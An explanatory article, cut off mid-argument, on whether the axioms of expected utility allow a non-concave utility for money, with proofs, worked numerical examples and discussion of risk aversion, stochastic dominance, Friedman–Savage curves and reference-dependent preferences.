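# Expected utility with a non-concave utility for money: which axioms hold and how the representation is proved

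## What do the axioms of expected utility say, and what is a non-concave utility for money?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose between options whose results are uncertain. A person gives each possible result a number, its utility, multiplies each utility by the probability of that result, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total. When the results are sums of money, the utilities form a curve over money. Economists usually assume this curve is concave, which means that each extra dollar adds less utility than the dollar before it. *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (2026), a paper on a rival theory of choice, describes concavity everywhere as the typical assumption. A concave curve represents caution about risk. But many people who insure their houses also take risks by buying lottery tickets, which is some reason to let the curve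 bend the other way over part of its length.

Whether the theory allows a non-concave utility curve depends on its axioms, a few conditions on a person's preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule of averaging utilities from these conditions in the 1940s.

### Lotteries and mixtures

A *lottery* is a probability distribution over amounts of money. A *simple lottery* has finitely many possible prizes, so a sure amount is a simple lottery with one prize. Amounts here are in thousands of dollars, from 0 to 100. Lottery $p$ pays 0 or 100 with probability one half each, and lottery $q$ pays 60 for certain.

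The *mixture* $ap + (1-a)q$ gives lottery $p$ with probability $a$ and lottery $q$ with probability $1-a$. Suppose $p$ pays 0 or 100 with equal probability and $q$ pays 60 for certain. With $a = 0.4$, the mixture pays 0 with probability 0.2, 100 with probability 0.2 and 60 with probability 0.6. Mixing averages the probabilities, not the prizes, so an even mixture of 0 and 100 is a coin toss between them, which differs from 50 for certain.

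One can picture a mixture as a draw in two stages, first for the lottery and then for the prize, but its definition uses only the final probabilities. The theory therefore excludes anyone who would pay for the suspense of a second draw, even before we assume any axioms.

### The three axioms

Write $p \succ q$ when the person prefers $p$ to $q$, $p \sim q$ when the person is indifferent, and $p \succsim q$ when one or the other holds. Von Neumann and Morgenstern phrased their own axioms tersely, and later writers tidied them up. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, uses a version that the economist Niels Erik Jensen published in 1967. It has three axioms, which apply to all lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$:

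- *Weak order.* The relation $\succsim$ is complete (for any two lotteries, $p \succsim q$ or $q \succsim p$) and transitive (if $p \succsim q$ and $q \succsim r$, then $p \succsim r$). The reason is that someone whose preferences run in a circle would accept a series of trades, each of them welcome, and end up worse off.
- *Independence.* If $p \succ q$, then $ap + (1-a)r \succ aq + (1-a)r$ for every $a$ strictly between 0 and 1. The reason is that both mixtures give $r$ with the same probability, so only the difference between $p$ and $q$ is left to decide the matter.
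- *Archimedean axiom.* If $p \succ q$ and $q \succ r$, then there are numbers $a$ and $b$ strictly between 0 and 1 such that $ap + (1-a)r \succ q$ and $q \succ bp + (1-b)r$. The reason is that no prize should be so good, or so terrible, that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

Jensen's independence axiom covers only strict preference. Fishburn derives the matching condition for indifference from Jensen's three axioms. Li (2025) assumes it as a separate axiom in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, a computer-checked version of the expected utility theorem.

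These reasons aren't equally strong. Li concedes that completeness is an idealisation, since people sometimes find two options hard to compare. It also has to cover lotteries that nobody will ever offer, and Schmeidler and Wakker (1990), in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, say that assuming all lotteries are available is sometimes "heroic". Fishburn regards the Archimedean axiom as more a concession to the real number system than a principle of rationality, though one with some common sense behind it.

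Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, give the example of a pessimist, who judges each lottery by its worst possible prize. These preferences violate two of the axioms. The pessimist prefers 60 for certain to a lottery that pays 100 with probability 0.999 and 0 otherwise, and would do so for any probability of 100 below 1, so the Archimedean axiom fails. Independence also fails, because the pessimist prefers 100 to 60 but is indifferent between a lottery with equal chances of 100 and 0 and one with equal chances of 60 and 0.

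People often violate the independence axiom, as Osborne and Rubinstein's data illustrate. They asked 7,932 students to choose between a 20% chance of 4,000 dollars and a 25% chance of 3,000, and also between an 80% chance of 4,000 and a certain 3,000. The most popular pair of answers, given by 44% of the students, was the 20% chance of 4,000 and the certain 3,000. If we set the utility of nothing at 0, which loses no generality, the first choice requires $0.2\,u(4000) > 0.25\,u(3000)$, or $0.8\,u(4000) > u(3000)$ after multiplying by four. The second requires the reverse. This is a version of the Allais paradox. A convex stretch in the utility curve may explain why someone gambles, but no curve of any shape can explain this pair of choices.

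### From preferences to a utility function

A *representation* is a function $U$ that gives every lottery a number in such a way that $p \succ q$ exactly when $U(p) > U(q)$. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns representations that are also affine, meaning that a mixture gets the matching weighted average:

$$U(ap + (1-a)q) = a\,U(p) + (1-a)\,U(q).$$

Preferences satisfy the three axioms exactly when an affine function $U$ represents them. Deriving the axioms from $U$ takes a few lines of algebra. The converse is harder, and its proof constructs $U$ from the preferences by finding, for each lottery, an equally good mixture of a better lottery and a worse one.

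Now let $u(x)$ be the number that $U$ gives to the sure amount $x$. Every simple lottery is a mixture of sure amounts, so applying the affine property over and over gives

$$U(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,u(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that $p$ pays $x$. This is the expected utility formula, and nobody had to assume it.

The function $u$ is unique up to scale and origin, meaning that if $u$ and $w$ both represent the preferences, then $w = cu + d$ for some positive $c$ and some $d$. Suppose someone is indifferent between 60 for certain and a lottery that pays 100 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Then every affine representation of this person's preferences must satisfy $u(60) = 0.7\,u(100) + 0.3\,u(0)$. An economist who sets $u(0) = 0$ and $u(100) = 100$ gets $u(60) = 70$. Another who sets $u(0) = 32$ and $u(100) = 212$ gets 158, just as 70 degrees Celsius is 158 degrees Fahrenheit. Each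 economist can choose two values freely, and the person's preferences determine the rest. This includes the utility of any amount above 100, because the person will be indifferent between 100 and some mixture of the larger amount with 0.

Multiplying $u$ by a positive number and adding a constant can't turn a concave stretch into a convex one, so where $u$ is concave or convex depends on the person's preferences and not on the choice of units. Squaring $u$ can change the curve's shape in this way. If $u$ is never negative, squaring it keeps the order of the sure amounts but reverses the ranking of some lotteries.

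### Bernoulli and von Neumann–Morgenstern

Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, proposed averaging utilities two centuries before the axioms, in a Latin paper of 1738 that appeared in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). He considered a very poor man who holds a ticket with equal chances of 20,000 ducats and nothing. Bernoulli thought it sensible for the poor man to sell the ticket for 9,000 ducats, a thousand below its average payout, and for a rich man to buy it at that price. He concluded that the worth of a prospect depends on the utility of the money to the person concerned. He assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth the person already has. The resulting utility function is a logarithm, which is concave, so even a fair bet lowers a player's expected utility. If two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on an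 even bet, each then holds a position worth $\sqrt{50 \times 150}$, or about 87 ducats, which is 13 less than before the bet.

Bernoulli allowed for exceptions, though he thought them exceedingly rare. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value that gain more highly than a poorer man would. The prisoner's utility jumps at 4,000 ducats, and a curve that jumps in the middle is not concave.

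Bernoulli started with the utility of wealth and derived the ranking of risky prospects from it, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived $u$ from preferences between lotteries. Fishburn illustrates the difference by asking which amount lies midway in utility between 0 and 100 dollars. In Bernoulli's approach, it is the amount $x$ for which the person prefers 100 to $x$ exactly as strongly as they prefer $x$ to 0. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern approach, it is the amount the person likes exactly as much as a coin toss between 0 and 100. This second definition doesn't use strength of preference.

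A person could get less satisfaction from each extra dollar than from the one before and still have a von Neumann–Morgenstern $u$ with convex stretches, because $u$ represents only the person's choices between lotteries. A convex stretch therefore doesn't mean that the person enjoys the second 10,000 dollars more than the first. By Fishburn's account, economists took about a decade to clear this up, partly because "utility" already meant satisfaction.

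### The shape of the curve

A function $u$ is *concave* on an interval if, for any amounts $x$ and $y$ in it and any $a$ between 0 and 1,

$$u(ax + (1-a)y) \ge a\,u(x) + (1-a)\,u(y).$$

A function is *concave* if the straight line between any two points on its curve never rises above the curve, and *convex* if the line never falls below it. A utility function is *non-concave* if it is convex but not straight on some interval, or if it jumps upward at a point inside its domain.

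A person is *risk-averse* if, for every lottery, receiving its average payout for certain is at least as good as the lottery. Osborne and Rubinstein use this definition and prove that, under expected utility, a person is risk-averse exactly when $u$ is concave. If a lottery pays $x$ with probability $a$ and $y$ otherwise, a risk-averse person likes the sure amount $ax + (1-a)y$ at least as much as the lottery. Written in utilities, this is the inequality above. Conversely, if $u$ is concave, Jensen's inequality (named after a different Jensen) extends the two-prize inequality to any finite number of prizes. The literature contains other definitions of risk aversion, but *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) shows that under expected utility they are all equivalent to concavity of $u$.

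The *certainty equivalent* of a lottery is the sure amount that a person likes exactly as much as the lottery. For a risk-averse person, it is never above the average payout.

Suppose money ranges from 0 to 100, in thousands of dollars, and a non-concave utility $u$ rises by 1.5 per unit up to 40, by 0.5 per unit from 40 to 60, and by 0.75 per unit from 60 to 100.

| Money (thousands of dollars) | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
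| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility $u$ | 0 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 85 | 100 |

The curve is concave from 0 to 60 and convex from 40 to 100, since its slope falls at 40 and rises at 60. The straight piece from 40 to 60 belongs to both ranges. Fishburn defines risk aversion through the second derivative of $u$, which doesn't exist at the kinks at 40 and 60, so Osborne and Rubinstein's definition is more convenient here.

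The coin toss between 0 and 100 has an expected utility of 50. Since $u$ reaches 50 at 33.3, the certainty equivalent is about 33,300 dollars, against an average payout of 50,000. This looks like ordinary risk aversion. A lottery that pays 100 with probability 1/3 and 40 with probability 2/3 has an average payout of 60, but its expected utility is 73.3, which is more than $u(60) = 70$. The person therefore prefers this lottery to its average payout, and the certainty equivalent is about 64,400 dollars. So a person with a single fixed utility curve can turn down some fair gambles and take others.

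*Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) states the same idea in terms of odds. A bet that may lose $\delta_1$ or gain $\delta_2$ is fair when the probability of winning is $\delta_1/(\delta_1 + \delta_2)$. An increasing $u$ is strictly concave exactly when the person always needs a higher probability than that to accept. In the example, someone who has 40 and may lose 20 or gain 20 needs a 75% chance of winning, while the fair chance is 50%. Someone who has 60 and may lose 20 or gain 40 needs only 25%, while the fair chance is 33%.

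The curve in the example switches between concave and convex only once. Economists call a curve that switches twice *doubly inflected*. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage drew one in 1948 that was concave, then convex, then concave, to explain why one person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Adding a flatter stretch beyond 100 would make the example doubly inflected too.

Such curves raise three separate questions. The first is whether a convex stretch, like the one between 40 and 100, conflicts with any of the axioms. The second is whether jumps do. The utility in the example has kinks but no jumps, whereas the utility of Bernoulli's prisoner jumps at the price of freedom, and a jump could violate conditions that a kink does not. The third concerns the range of money. In the example no lottery can pay more than 100, so $u$ stays between 0 and 100. If the last stretch kept rising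 without limit, a lottery with infinitely many prizes could have infinite expected utility. The same can happen with Bernoulli's logarithm when prizes are unbounded, even though it is concave everywhere.

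## Which axioms survive when utility is non-concave?

Weak order, independence and the Archimedean axiom all hold when utility is non-concave. Any ranking of simple lotteries by the expected value of a real-valued function $u$ of money satisfies them, whatever the shape of $u$. If $u$ has a convex stretch, the ranking violates risk aversion, which economists often assume alongside the axioms but which isn't one of them.

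### The proof for simple lotteries

Fishburn calls this half of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem simple and leaves it to the reader. Let $E_u(p) = \sum_x p(x)u(x)$ be the expected utility of a simple lottery $p$, and let $p \succ q$ mean that $E_u(p) > E_u(q)$. The mixture $ap + (1-a)q$ pays $x$ with probability $ap(x) + (1-a)q(x)$, so splitting the sum in two gives

$$E_u(ap + (1-a)q) = a\,E_u(p) + (1-a)\,E_u(q).$$

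The checks are then short:

- *Completeness.* For any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other.
- *Transitivity.* If $E_u(p) \ge E_u(q)$ and $E_u(q) \ge E_u(r)$, then $E_u(p) \ge E_u(r)$.
- *Independence.* By the identity, the expected utilities of $ap + (1-a)r$ and $aq + (1-a)r$ differ by $a\,[E_u(p) - E_u(q)]$, which is positive when $p \succ q$.
- *Archimedean axiom.* Suppose $E_u(p) > E_u(q) > E_u(r)$, and let $t = \frac{E_u(q) - E_u(r)}{E_u(p) - E_u(r)}$, which lies strictly between 0 and 1. The mixture $ap + (1-a)r$ is better than $q$ when $a > t$ and worse when $a < t$.

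In the running example, let $p$ be an even chance of 40 or 80 (expected utility 72.5), $q$ a sure 60 (utility 70) and $r$ a sure 0. Then $t$ is about 0.966. A 97% chance of playing $p$, with nothing otherwise, is better than 60 for certain, and a 96% chance is worse.

The proof does not use the slope of $u$, so it works even for an implausible $u$. Suppose $u(x)$ is 1 when $x$ is a whole number of dollars and 0 otherwise. Someone with this utility prefers 3 dollars to 3.50 and is indifferent between 3 dollars and a million, yet satisfies all three axioms. So $u$ can have jumps. It can also rise without limit, because each lottery has finitely many prizes and its expected utility is therefore finite.

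Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, checked both directions of the theorem with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Their version allows any non-empty finite set of outcomes and any real-valued function $u$ on that set. The outcomes needn't be sums of money or even numbers, so concavity cannot be one of the theorem's assumptions. A finite set is enough for the checks above, because each axiom compares at most three lotteries and their mixtures, and three simple lotteries have only finitely many prizes between them.

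Other versions of the axioms also hold whatever the shape of $u$. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare present the version that Herstein and Milnor published in 1953. Its independence axiom covers only even mixtures: if $p \sim q$, then $\frac{1}{2}p + \frac{1}{2}r \sim \frac{1}{2}q + \frac{1}{2}r$. This follows from the identity. Its continuity axiom is stronger than the Archimedean axiom. It requires that the values of $a$ for which $ap + (1-a)r$ is at least as good as $q$ form a closed set, and likewise for "at most as good". Under expected utility, those values solve a linear inequality, so they form a closed interval or an empty set.

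### Curved in money, linear in probability

Expected utility has to be linear in probabilities but not in money, so it allows a non-concave utility curve. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, compares it with the older rule of ranking gambles by average payout, $\sum_i x_i p_i$, which is linear in both prizes and probabilities. Expected utility, $\sum_i u(x_i) p_i$, keeps only the linearity in probabilities.

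In the running example, a 50% chance of 40 and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of 30. Doubling the probability gives 40 for certain and doubles expected utility to 60. Doubling the prize instead gives a 50% chance of 80 and raises expected utility only to 42.5. When $u(0) = 0$, doubling the probability doubles expected utility for every $u$, while the effect of doubling the prize depends on $u$.

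The difference is visible in a diagram that economists call the probability triangle. Fix three prizes $x_1 < x_2 < x_3$, and let $p_1$ and $p_3$ be the probabilities of the lowest and the highest. The middle prize gets the remaining probability, $1 - p_1 - p_3$. Each lottery over the three prizes is then a point, with $p_1$ on the horizontal axis and $p_3$ on the vertical axis, and the corner at $(0, 0)$ is the middle prize for certain. The expected utility at a point is

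$$u(x_2) - [u(x_2) - u(x_1)]\,p_1 + [u(x_3) - u(x_2)]\,p_3.$$

An indifference curve connects the points where this expression has the same value. The three utilities are constants, so the curve is a straight line, and if $u$ is increasing its slope is

$$\frac{u(x_2) - u(x_1)}{u(x_3) - u(x_2)}.$$

The slope does not depend on the probabilities, so all the lines in a triangle are parallel. Machina notes that the slope of a single line therefore determines a person's preferences over the whole triangle.

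The shape of $u$ affects how steep the lines are. Lotteries with the same average payout also lie on parallel lines, with slope $(x_2 - x_1)/(x_3 - x_2)$. Moving up and to the right along one of these lines shifts probability from the middle prize to the two extremes and leaves the average alone. If the indifference lines are steeper than the equal-average lines, the person dislikes this move, and if they are flatter, the person likes it. For equally spaced prizes the equal-average lines have slope 1. The running example gives:

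| Prizes | Utilities | Slope of indifference lines | Attitude to risk in this triangle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 20, 40 | 0, 30, 60 | 1 | neutral |
| 20, 40, 60 | 30, 60, 70 | 3 | averse |
| 40, 60, 80 | 60, 70, 85 | 0.67 | seeking |
| 0, 50, 100 | 0, 65, 100 | 1.86 | averse |

The person's attitude to such moves is the same everywhere within a triangle. When $u$ is partly convex, that attitude can change only between triangles with different prizes. An increasing $u$ is concave exactly when the indifference lines are at least as steep as the equal-average lines in every triangle.

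A violation of independence, by contrast, means that the lines within one triangle are no longer parallel. In Osborne and Rubinstein's survey, the most popular pair of answers was a certain 3,000 dollars over an 80% chance of 4,000, and a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. In the triangle for the prizes 0, 3,000 and 4,000, the first two options are at $(0, 0)$ and $(0.2, 0.8)$, and the second two are at $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.75, 0)$. The segment between the two options has slope 4 in both questions. Someone with parallel indifference lines steeper than 4 chooses the 3,000 prize both times, and someone with flatter lines chooses the 4,000 prize both times. The popular answers therefore need lines steeper than 4 near $(0, 0)$ and flatter than 4 near $(0.75, 0)$. Machina describes such curves as "fanning out" and reports that experiments find the pattern systematically. Changing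 the curvature of $u$ changes the lines' common slope but can't make them fan out.

### What a convex stretch costs

The person in the running example prefers an even chance of 40 or 80 (expected utility 72.5) to a sure 60 (utility 70), but prefers a sure 40 (utility 60) to an even chance of 20 or 60 (expected utility 50). Each gamble wins or loses 20,000 dollars on a fair coin flip. Risk aversion fails because it requires refusing both gambles, and the person accepts the first.

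Risk aversion is an extra condition that makes sense only if the prizes are quantities we can average and the average, such as that of 40 and 80, is also a prize. The three axioms involve only averages of probabilities. Fishburn remarks that the set of outcomes enters von Neumann and Morgenstern's formal theory "almost as an afterthought", when someone interprets the objects of preference as probability distributions.

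Economists would lose less than one might expect by giving up concavity. Fishburn sets out the theory of comparative risk aversion that John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In this theory, a person with utility $u^*$ requires at least as large a risk premium as a person with utility $u$, for every simple lottery, exactly when $u^* = f(u)$ for some increasing concave function $f$. The risk premium is the average payout minus the certainty equivalent. Neither $u$ nor $u^*$ needs to be concave, because the proof applies Jensen's inequality to $f$, not to $u$. The expected value of $f(u)$ is at most $f$ of the expected value of $u$, so the certainty equivalent under $u^*$ can't be higher than under $u$.

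For example, multiplying every increase in the running $u$ above a utility of 70 by 0.8 is a concave change. The new curve gives 80 a utility of 82. It is still non-concave, with slope 0.5 below 60 and 0.6 above. The certainty equivalent of the even chance of 40 or 80 falls from about 63.3 to 61.7, so the risk premium rises from about −3.3 to −1.7. A person with the new curve still seeks risk in this range, but less than a person with the original curve.

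The portfolio result that usually accompanies this theorem does need concavity. In that result, the more risk-averse of two investors puts at least as much into a riskless asset when the alternative is a risky asset with a higher expected return. Fishburn states it only for the case where both investors' utility curves are concave.

### Which conditions do restrict the curve

Two other conditions on preferences restrict the shape of $u$. Unlike the three axioms, they refer to amounts of money. Monotonicity makes $u$ nondecreasing, and aversion to spreads makes it concave.

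Let $F(x)$ and $G(x)$ be the probabilities that lotteries $F$ and $G$ pay $x$ or less. Lottery $F$ first-order dominates $G$ when $F(x) \le G(x)$ for every $x$, meaning that $F$ is at least as likely as $G$ to pay more than any given amount. Monotonicity requires that a dominating lottery be at least as good as the one it dominates. Under expected utility, this holds exactly when $u$ is nondecreasing.

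One direction is immediate. If $x < y$, then $y$ for certain dominates $x$ for certain, so monotonicity gives $u(y) \ge u(x)$. For the other direction, list all the prizes of the two lotteries in order as $x_1 < x_2 < \dots < x_n$. Rearranging the sums gives

$$E_u(F) - E_u(G) = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} [u(x_{i+1}) - u(x_i)]\,[G(x_i) - F(x_i)].$$

If $u$ is nondecreasing and $F$ dominates $G$, no factor on the right is negative, so $F$ is at least as good as $G$. The $u$ in the running example increases everywhere, so this result holds for it despite its convex stretch.

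MIT's lecture notes *Stochastic Dominance* prove a companion theorem that $F$ dominates $G$ exactly when every weakly increasing $u$ gives $F$ at least as high an expected utility as $G$. Suppose $F$ does not dominate $G$, so that $F(x^*) > G(x^*)$ at some amount $x^*$. Then a utility that is 1 above $x^*$ and 0 otherwise gives $G$ the higher expected utility. This utility is non-concave, and the proof wouldn't work without functions like it. If the theorem allowed only concave utilities, a sure 60 would dominate the even chance of 40 or 80, although the gamble is more likely to pay more than 70.

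The condition that forces concavity is that a person never prefers a mean-preserving spread to the original lottery. A lottery $G$ is a *mean-preserving spread* of $F$ if adding a gamble that averages zero to each prize of $F$ gives $G$. Replacing a sure 60 with an even chance of 40 or 80 is such a spread. Under expected utility, the condition holds exactly when $u$ is concave. If $u$ is concave, Jensen's inequality applies to the gamble added at each prize, so no addition raises expected utility. Conversely, every lottery is a spread of its own average payout, so a person who never prefers a spread is risk-averse, which makes $u$ concave.

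The MIT notes also derive a formula that gives the size of the effect. Let $I(t)$ be the area under $F$ minus the area under $G$, up to the amount $t$. If the two lotteries have the same average and $u$ is smooth, integrating by parts twice gives

$$E_u(F) - E_u(G) = \int u''(x)\,I(x)\,dx.$$

When $G$ is a spread of $F$, the area $I$ is never positive, so a concave $u$ makes the integral positive or zero. A curve made of straight pieces has no second derivative at its kinks, but the formula still works if we replace the integral with the sum of the change in slope at each kink times $I$ there.

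In the running example the slope falls by 1 at 40 and rises by 0.25 at 60. For a sure 60 against an even chance of 40 or 80, $I$ is 0 at 40 and −10 at 60. The formula gives $0.25 \times (-10) = -2.5$, which matches the difference in expected utility, 70 minus 72.5. For a sure 50 against an even chance of 0 or 100, $I$ is −20 at both kinks. The concave kink contributes 20 and the convex one −5, so the sure amount has the higher expected utility by 15. Someone whose utility has a convex stretch can therefore still refuse a large fair gamble over the whole range, because the gamble also spans the concave kink, where the slope changes more.

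### The concavity proof of Delbaen, Drapeau and Kupper

Monotonicity and aversion to spreads combine into a single condition, that a lottery ranks at least as high as any lottery it second-order dominates. A lottery $p$ *second-order dominates* $q$ if every continuous, nondecreasing, concave function has at least as high an expected value under $p$ as under $q$. In *A von Neumann–Morgenstern Representation Result without Weak Continuity Assumption*, Delbaen, Drapeau and Kupper (2011) prove that if preferences over lotteries with bounded range satisfy this condition and the three axioms, then expected utility with a nondecreasing concave $u$ represents them.

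1. Suppose $p$ first-order dominates $q$. Then every continuous nondecreasing function has at least as high an expected value under $p$. This includes the concave ones, so $p$ also second-order dominates $q$, and the person ranks $p$ at least as high. The preferences therefore satisfy monotonicity.
2. Given the three axioms and monotonicity, expected utility with some nondecreasing $u$ represents the preferences. For simple lotteries this follows from the affine formula and the result on monotonicity above. For other lotteries with bounded range it takes a longer argument.
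3. Take any amounts $x$ and $y$ and any $a$ between 0 and 1. Every concave function $w$ satisfies $w(ax + (1-a)y) \ge a\,w(x) + (1-a)\,w(y)$. So the sure amount $ax + (1-a)y$ second-order dominates the lottery that pays $x$ with probability $a$ and $y$ otherwise, and the person ranks it at least as high. Written in utilities, this is $u(ax + (1-a)y) \ge a\,u(x) + (1-a)\,u(y)$, so $u$ is concave.

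The proof gets the concavity of $u$ only from the dominance condition. If first-order dominance replaces that condition, step 3 no longer applies, and $u$ can have any nondecreasing shape.

Delbaen and colleagues also conclude that $u$ is continuous and that every lottery has a certainty equivalent. Both conclusions can fail if $u$ jumps at the lowest amount in the range. Let money run from 0 to 100, with $u(0) = 0$ and $u(x) = 1$ for every $x$ above 0. This $u$ is nondecreasing and concave, and its ranking respects second-order dominance because $u$ is the limit of the continuous concave functions $\min(nx, 1)$ as $n$ grows. But an even chance of 0 or 100 has expected utility 1/2, and no sure amount has that utility, so the lottery has no certainty equivalent.

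### Gains, losses and a fixed reference point

So far the prizes have been sums of money, without any decision about whether they are a person's total wealth or changes in it. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, point out that the axioms leave this open, and that some well-known criticism of expected utility depends on it. The economist Matthew Rabin argued in 2000 from a person who refuses an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110, and who does so at every level of wealth. If $u$ is a concave function of total wealth, refusing the bet implies

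$$110\,u'(w + 110) \le 100\,u'(w - 100).$$

So each additional 210 dollars of wealth multiplies the value of an extra dollar by at most 100/110. Cox and Sadiraj show that such a person must also refuse any even bet with a possible loss of 1,680 dollars, no matter how large the possible gain. Rabin and Richard Thaler concluded that expected utility theory is implausible.

Cox and Sadiraj reply that the argument concerns one model within the theory, which assumes that utility is concave and depends on final wealth. The axioms include neither assumption. Suppose the prizes are changes in wealth, $y$, with utility $0.9y + 0.1$ below 1 dollar and $y^{0.9}$ from 1 dollar up. This person refuses the small bet at every level of wealth but accepts an even chance of losing 1,680 dollars or gaining 3,412. The example answers Rabin and Thaler's general claim, but in an earlier paper, *Risk Aversion and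 Expected Utility Theory* (2001), Cox and Sadiraj acknowledge that in such a model the amount someone invests in a risky asset doesn't vary with initial wealth, which they find implausible. They propose a utility function of both initial wealth and income, in which wealth can affect attitudes to risk.

The earlier paper applies the same reasoning to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. If gains and losses are measured from a fixed reference point, the expected utility formula still holds and the indifference lines in the probability triangle stay straight and parallel. The utility curve can have a kink at the reference point, or be convex for losses, without violating independence.

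### When the reference point moves with the lottery

Independence can fail if the reference point depends on the lottery. Suppose a person takes a lottery's average payout as the reference point, and values the lottery at that average, plus the expected gain above it, minus twice the expected loss below it. An even chance of 20 or 100 has an average of 60, an expected gain of 20 and an expected loss of 20, so its value is $60 + 20 - 40 = 40$. A sure 36 has no gains or losses, so its value is 36 and the person prefers the gamble.

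Mixing each option in equal proportions with a sure 36 leaves the sure amount unchanged and turns the gamble into a lottery that pays 36 with probability 1/2, and 20 or 100 with probability 1/4 each. The lottery's average is 48, its expected gain is 13 and its expected loss is 13, so its value is $48 + 13 - 26 = 35$. The person now prefers the sure 36, which violates independence. A payment of 36 is neither a gain nor a loss when it is certain, but it is a loss of 12 when the average is 48.

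The person's curve is concave, with slope 2 for losses and slope 1 for gains, so convexity does not cause this failure. If we fix the reference point at 36 and keep the same curve, the gamble has a value of 16, the mixture 8 and the sure amount 0, as independence requires.

Machina explains the argument for independence with a coin toss. If it lands tails, you get the same third lottery whatever you chose, and if it lands heads, you face the original choice between two lotteries, so you should choose as you would without the coin. Someone whose reference point moves rejects the last step, because what tails would have paid affects how they value the outcomes on heads. Machina explains fanning out in a similar way, saying that people want to bear less risk on heads when the prospects on tails are better.

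Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, builds a moving reference point into the axioms. Completeness, transitivity and a continuity axiom like Herstein and Milnor's stay as they were. Independence holds only when the two mixtures share the same reference point and no prize crosses from the gain side to the loss side. The reference point is one of the lottery's own prizes, the one that maximises a particular trade-off between gains and losses, so mixing in a new prize can move it. The value of a lottery is

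$$\sum_{\text{gains}} p(x)\,v_g(x) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{\text{losses}} p(x)\,v_\ell(x),$$

where $v_g$ and $v_\ell$ are separate utility functions for gains and losses. The weight $1/\lambda$ on losses shrinks as the prizes spread further apart. *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (2026) applies the same restricted independence axiom to the gap between what people will accept to give something up and what they will pay to get it.

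If all prizes in the lotteries being compared are gains, Charles-Cadogan's formula reduces to ordinary expected utility with $v_g$, so the full independence axiom holds. For other lotteries, the formula can produce the choices in the Allais paradox without changing any probabilities, but only if $v_g$ and $v_\ell$ satisfy two further inequalities.

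## What choices does a non-concave utility produce, and do people make them?

*Friedman's Risky Methodology* (Starmer, 2004) lists five everyday facts about risk that Friedman and Savage wanted their doubly inflected curve to explain, one of which is that people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Someone with a concave curve will pay more than the fair price for insurance but will never buy an unfair lottery ticket. Friedman and Savage thought that the economist Alfred Marshall had seen this conflict and given up the wrong assumption. Marshall kept the assumption that each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, and stopped using utility to explain risky choices. He could have dropped that assumption instead, since his analysis of riskless choices didn't need it.

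### Insurance and a lottery ticket

Suppose the person in the running example has 60 and faces a 10% risk of losing 40. Without insurance, expected utility is $0.9 \times 70 + 0.1 \times 30 = 66$. A certain wealth of 52 also has utility 66, so the person will pay up to 8 for full insurance, twice the fair price of 4.

A lottery ticket costs 1 and raises the person's wealth to 100 if it wins. If it loses, wealth falls to 59, where utility is 69.5. With a chance $p$ of winning, the person buys the ticket when

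$$100p + 69.5(1-p) > 70,$$

which means at any chance above 1 in 61. The fair chance is 1 in 41, because a winner gains 40 and a loser loses 1. At a chance of 1 in 50, the ticket pays back only 82 cents per dollar on average, and the person still buys it. Buying the insurance first makes little difference. Someone who has paid 4 for it, and so has 56, will buy a ticket with the same prize at any chance above 1 in 59.

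The two purchases involve different parts of the curve. A loss of 40 would take the person into the range below 40, where each thousand dollars is worth 1.5 units of utility. The ticket price comes out of the range where a thousand is worth 0.5, and the prize lies where it is worth 0.75. To insure against a small loss, such as a 10% risk of losing 10, this person would pay at most the fair price of 1.

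Friedman and Savage made their curve flatten again at the top because lotteries usually have several prizes rather than one enormous one. Suppose the running curve continued beyond 100 with a slope of 0.25. For someone with 60, a 1 in 100 chance of reaching 100 would add 0.3 to expected utility. A 1 in 200 chance of reaching 140 would cost the promoter the same on average but add only 0.2, so the promoter gains by splitting the jackpot.

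The writer George Szpiro uses the example of Bob, a worker, to show why someone's curve could have this shape. Bob's curve bends upwards between 30,000 and 35,000 dollars because every dollar in that range brings him closer to the middle class. He insures his belongings to avoid falling into poverty and buys lottery tickets in the hope of moving up.

Friedman and Savage expected readers to object that nobody consults a "wiggly utility curve" before buying insurance. They replied that people need only behave as if they consulted one, and that the only test is whether the predictions are accurate. But they had little data for that test. A Federal Reserve Board paper calls the evidence that motivated them anecdotal, and argues that finding many people who both gamble and buy voluntary insurance would raise confidence in their curve. That finding could still have other explanations, since people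 may also gamble for fun or misjudge the odds.

### When every fair gamble is on offer

Suppose a casino offers this person every fair gamble with prizes between 0 and 100. At a wealth of 60, the best one is the earlier gamble, a 2/3 chance of 40 and a 1/3 chance of 100, which has an expected utility of 73.3.

To see that no fair gamble does better, draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below $u$ and call it $\hat u$. This is the *least concave cover* of $u$, and replacing $u$ with it is known as *concavification*. In the example, $\hat u$ follows $u$ up to 40 and then runs straight to 100 with a slope of 2/3. If a lottery $p$ has an average payout of $w$, then

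$$E_u(p) \le E_{\hat u}(p) \le \hat u(w).$$

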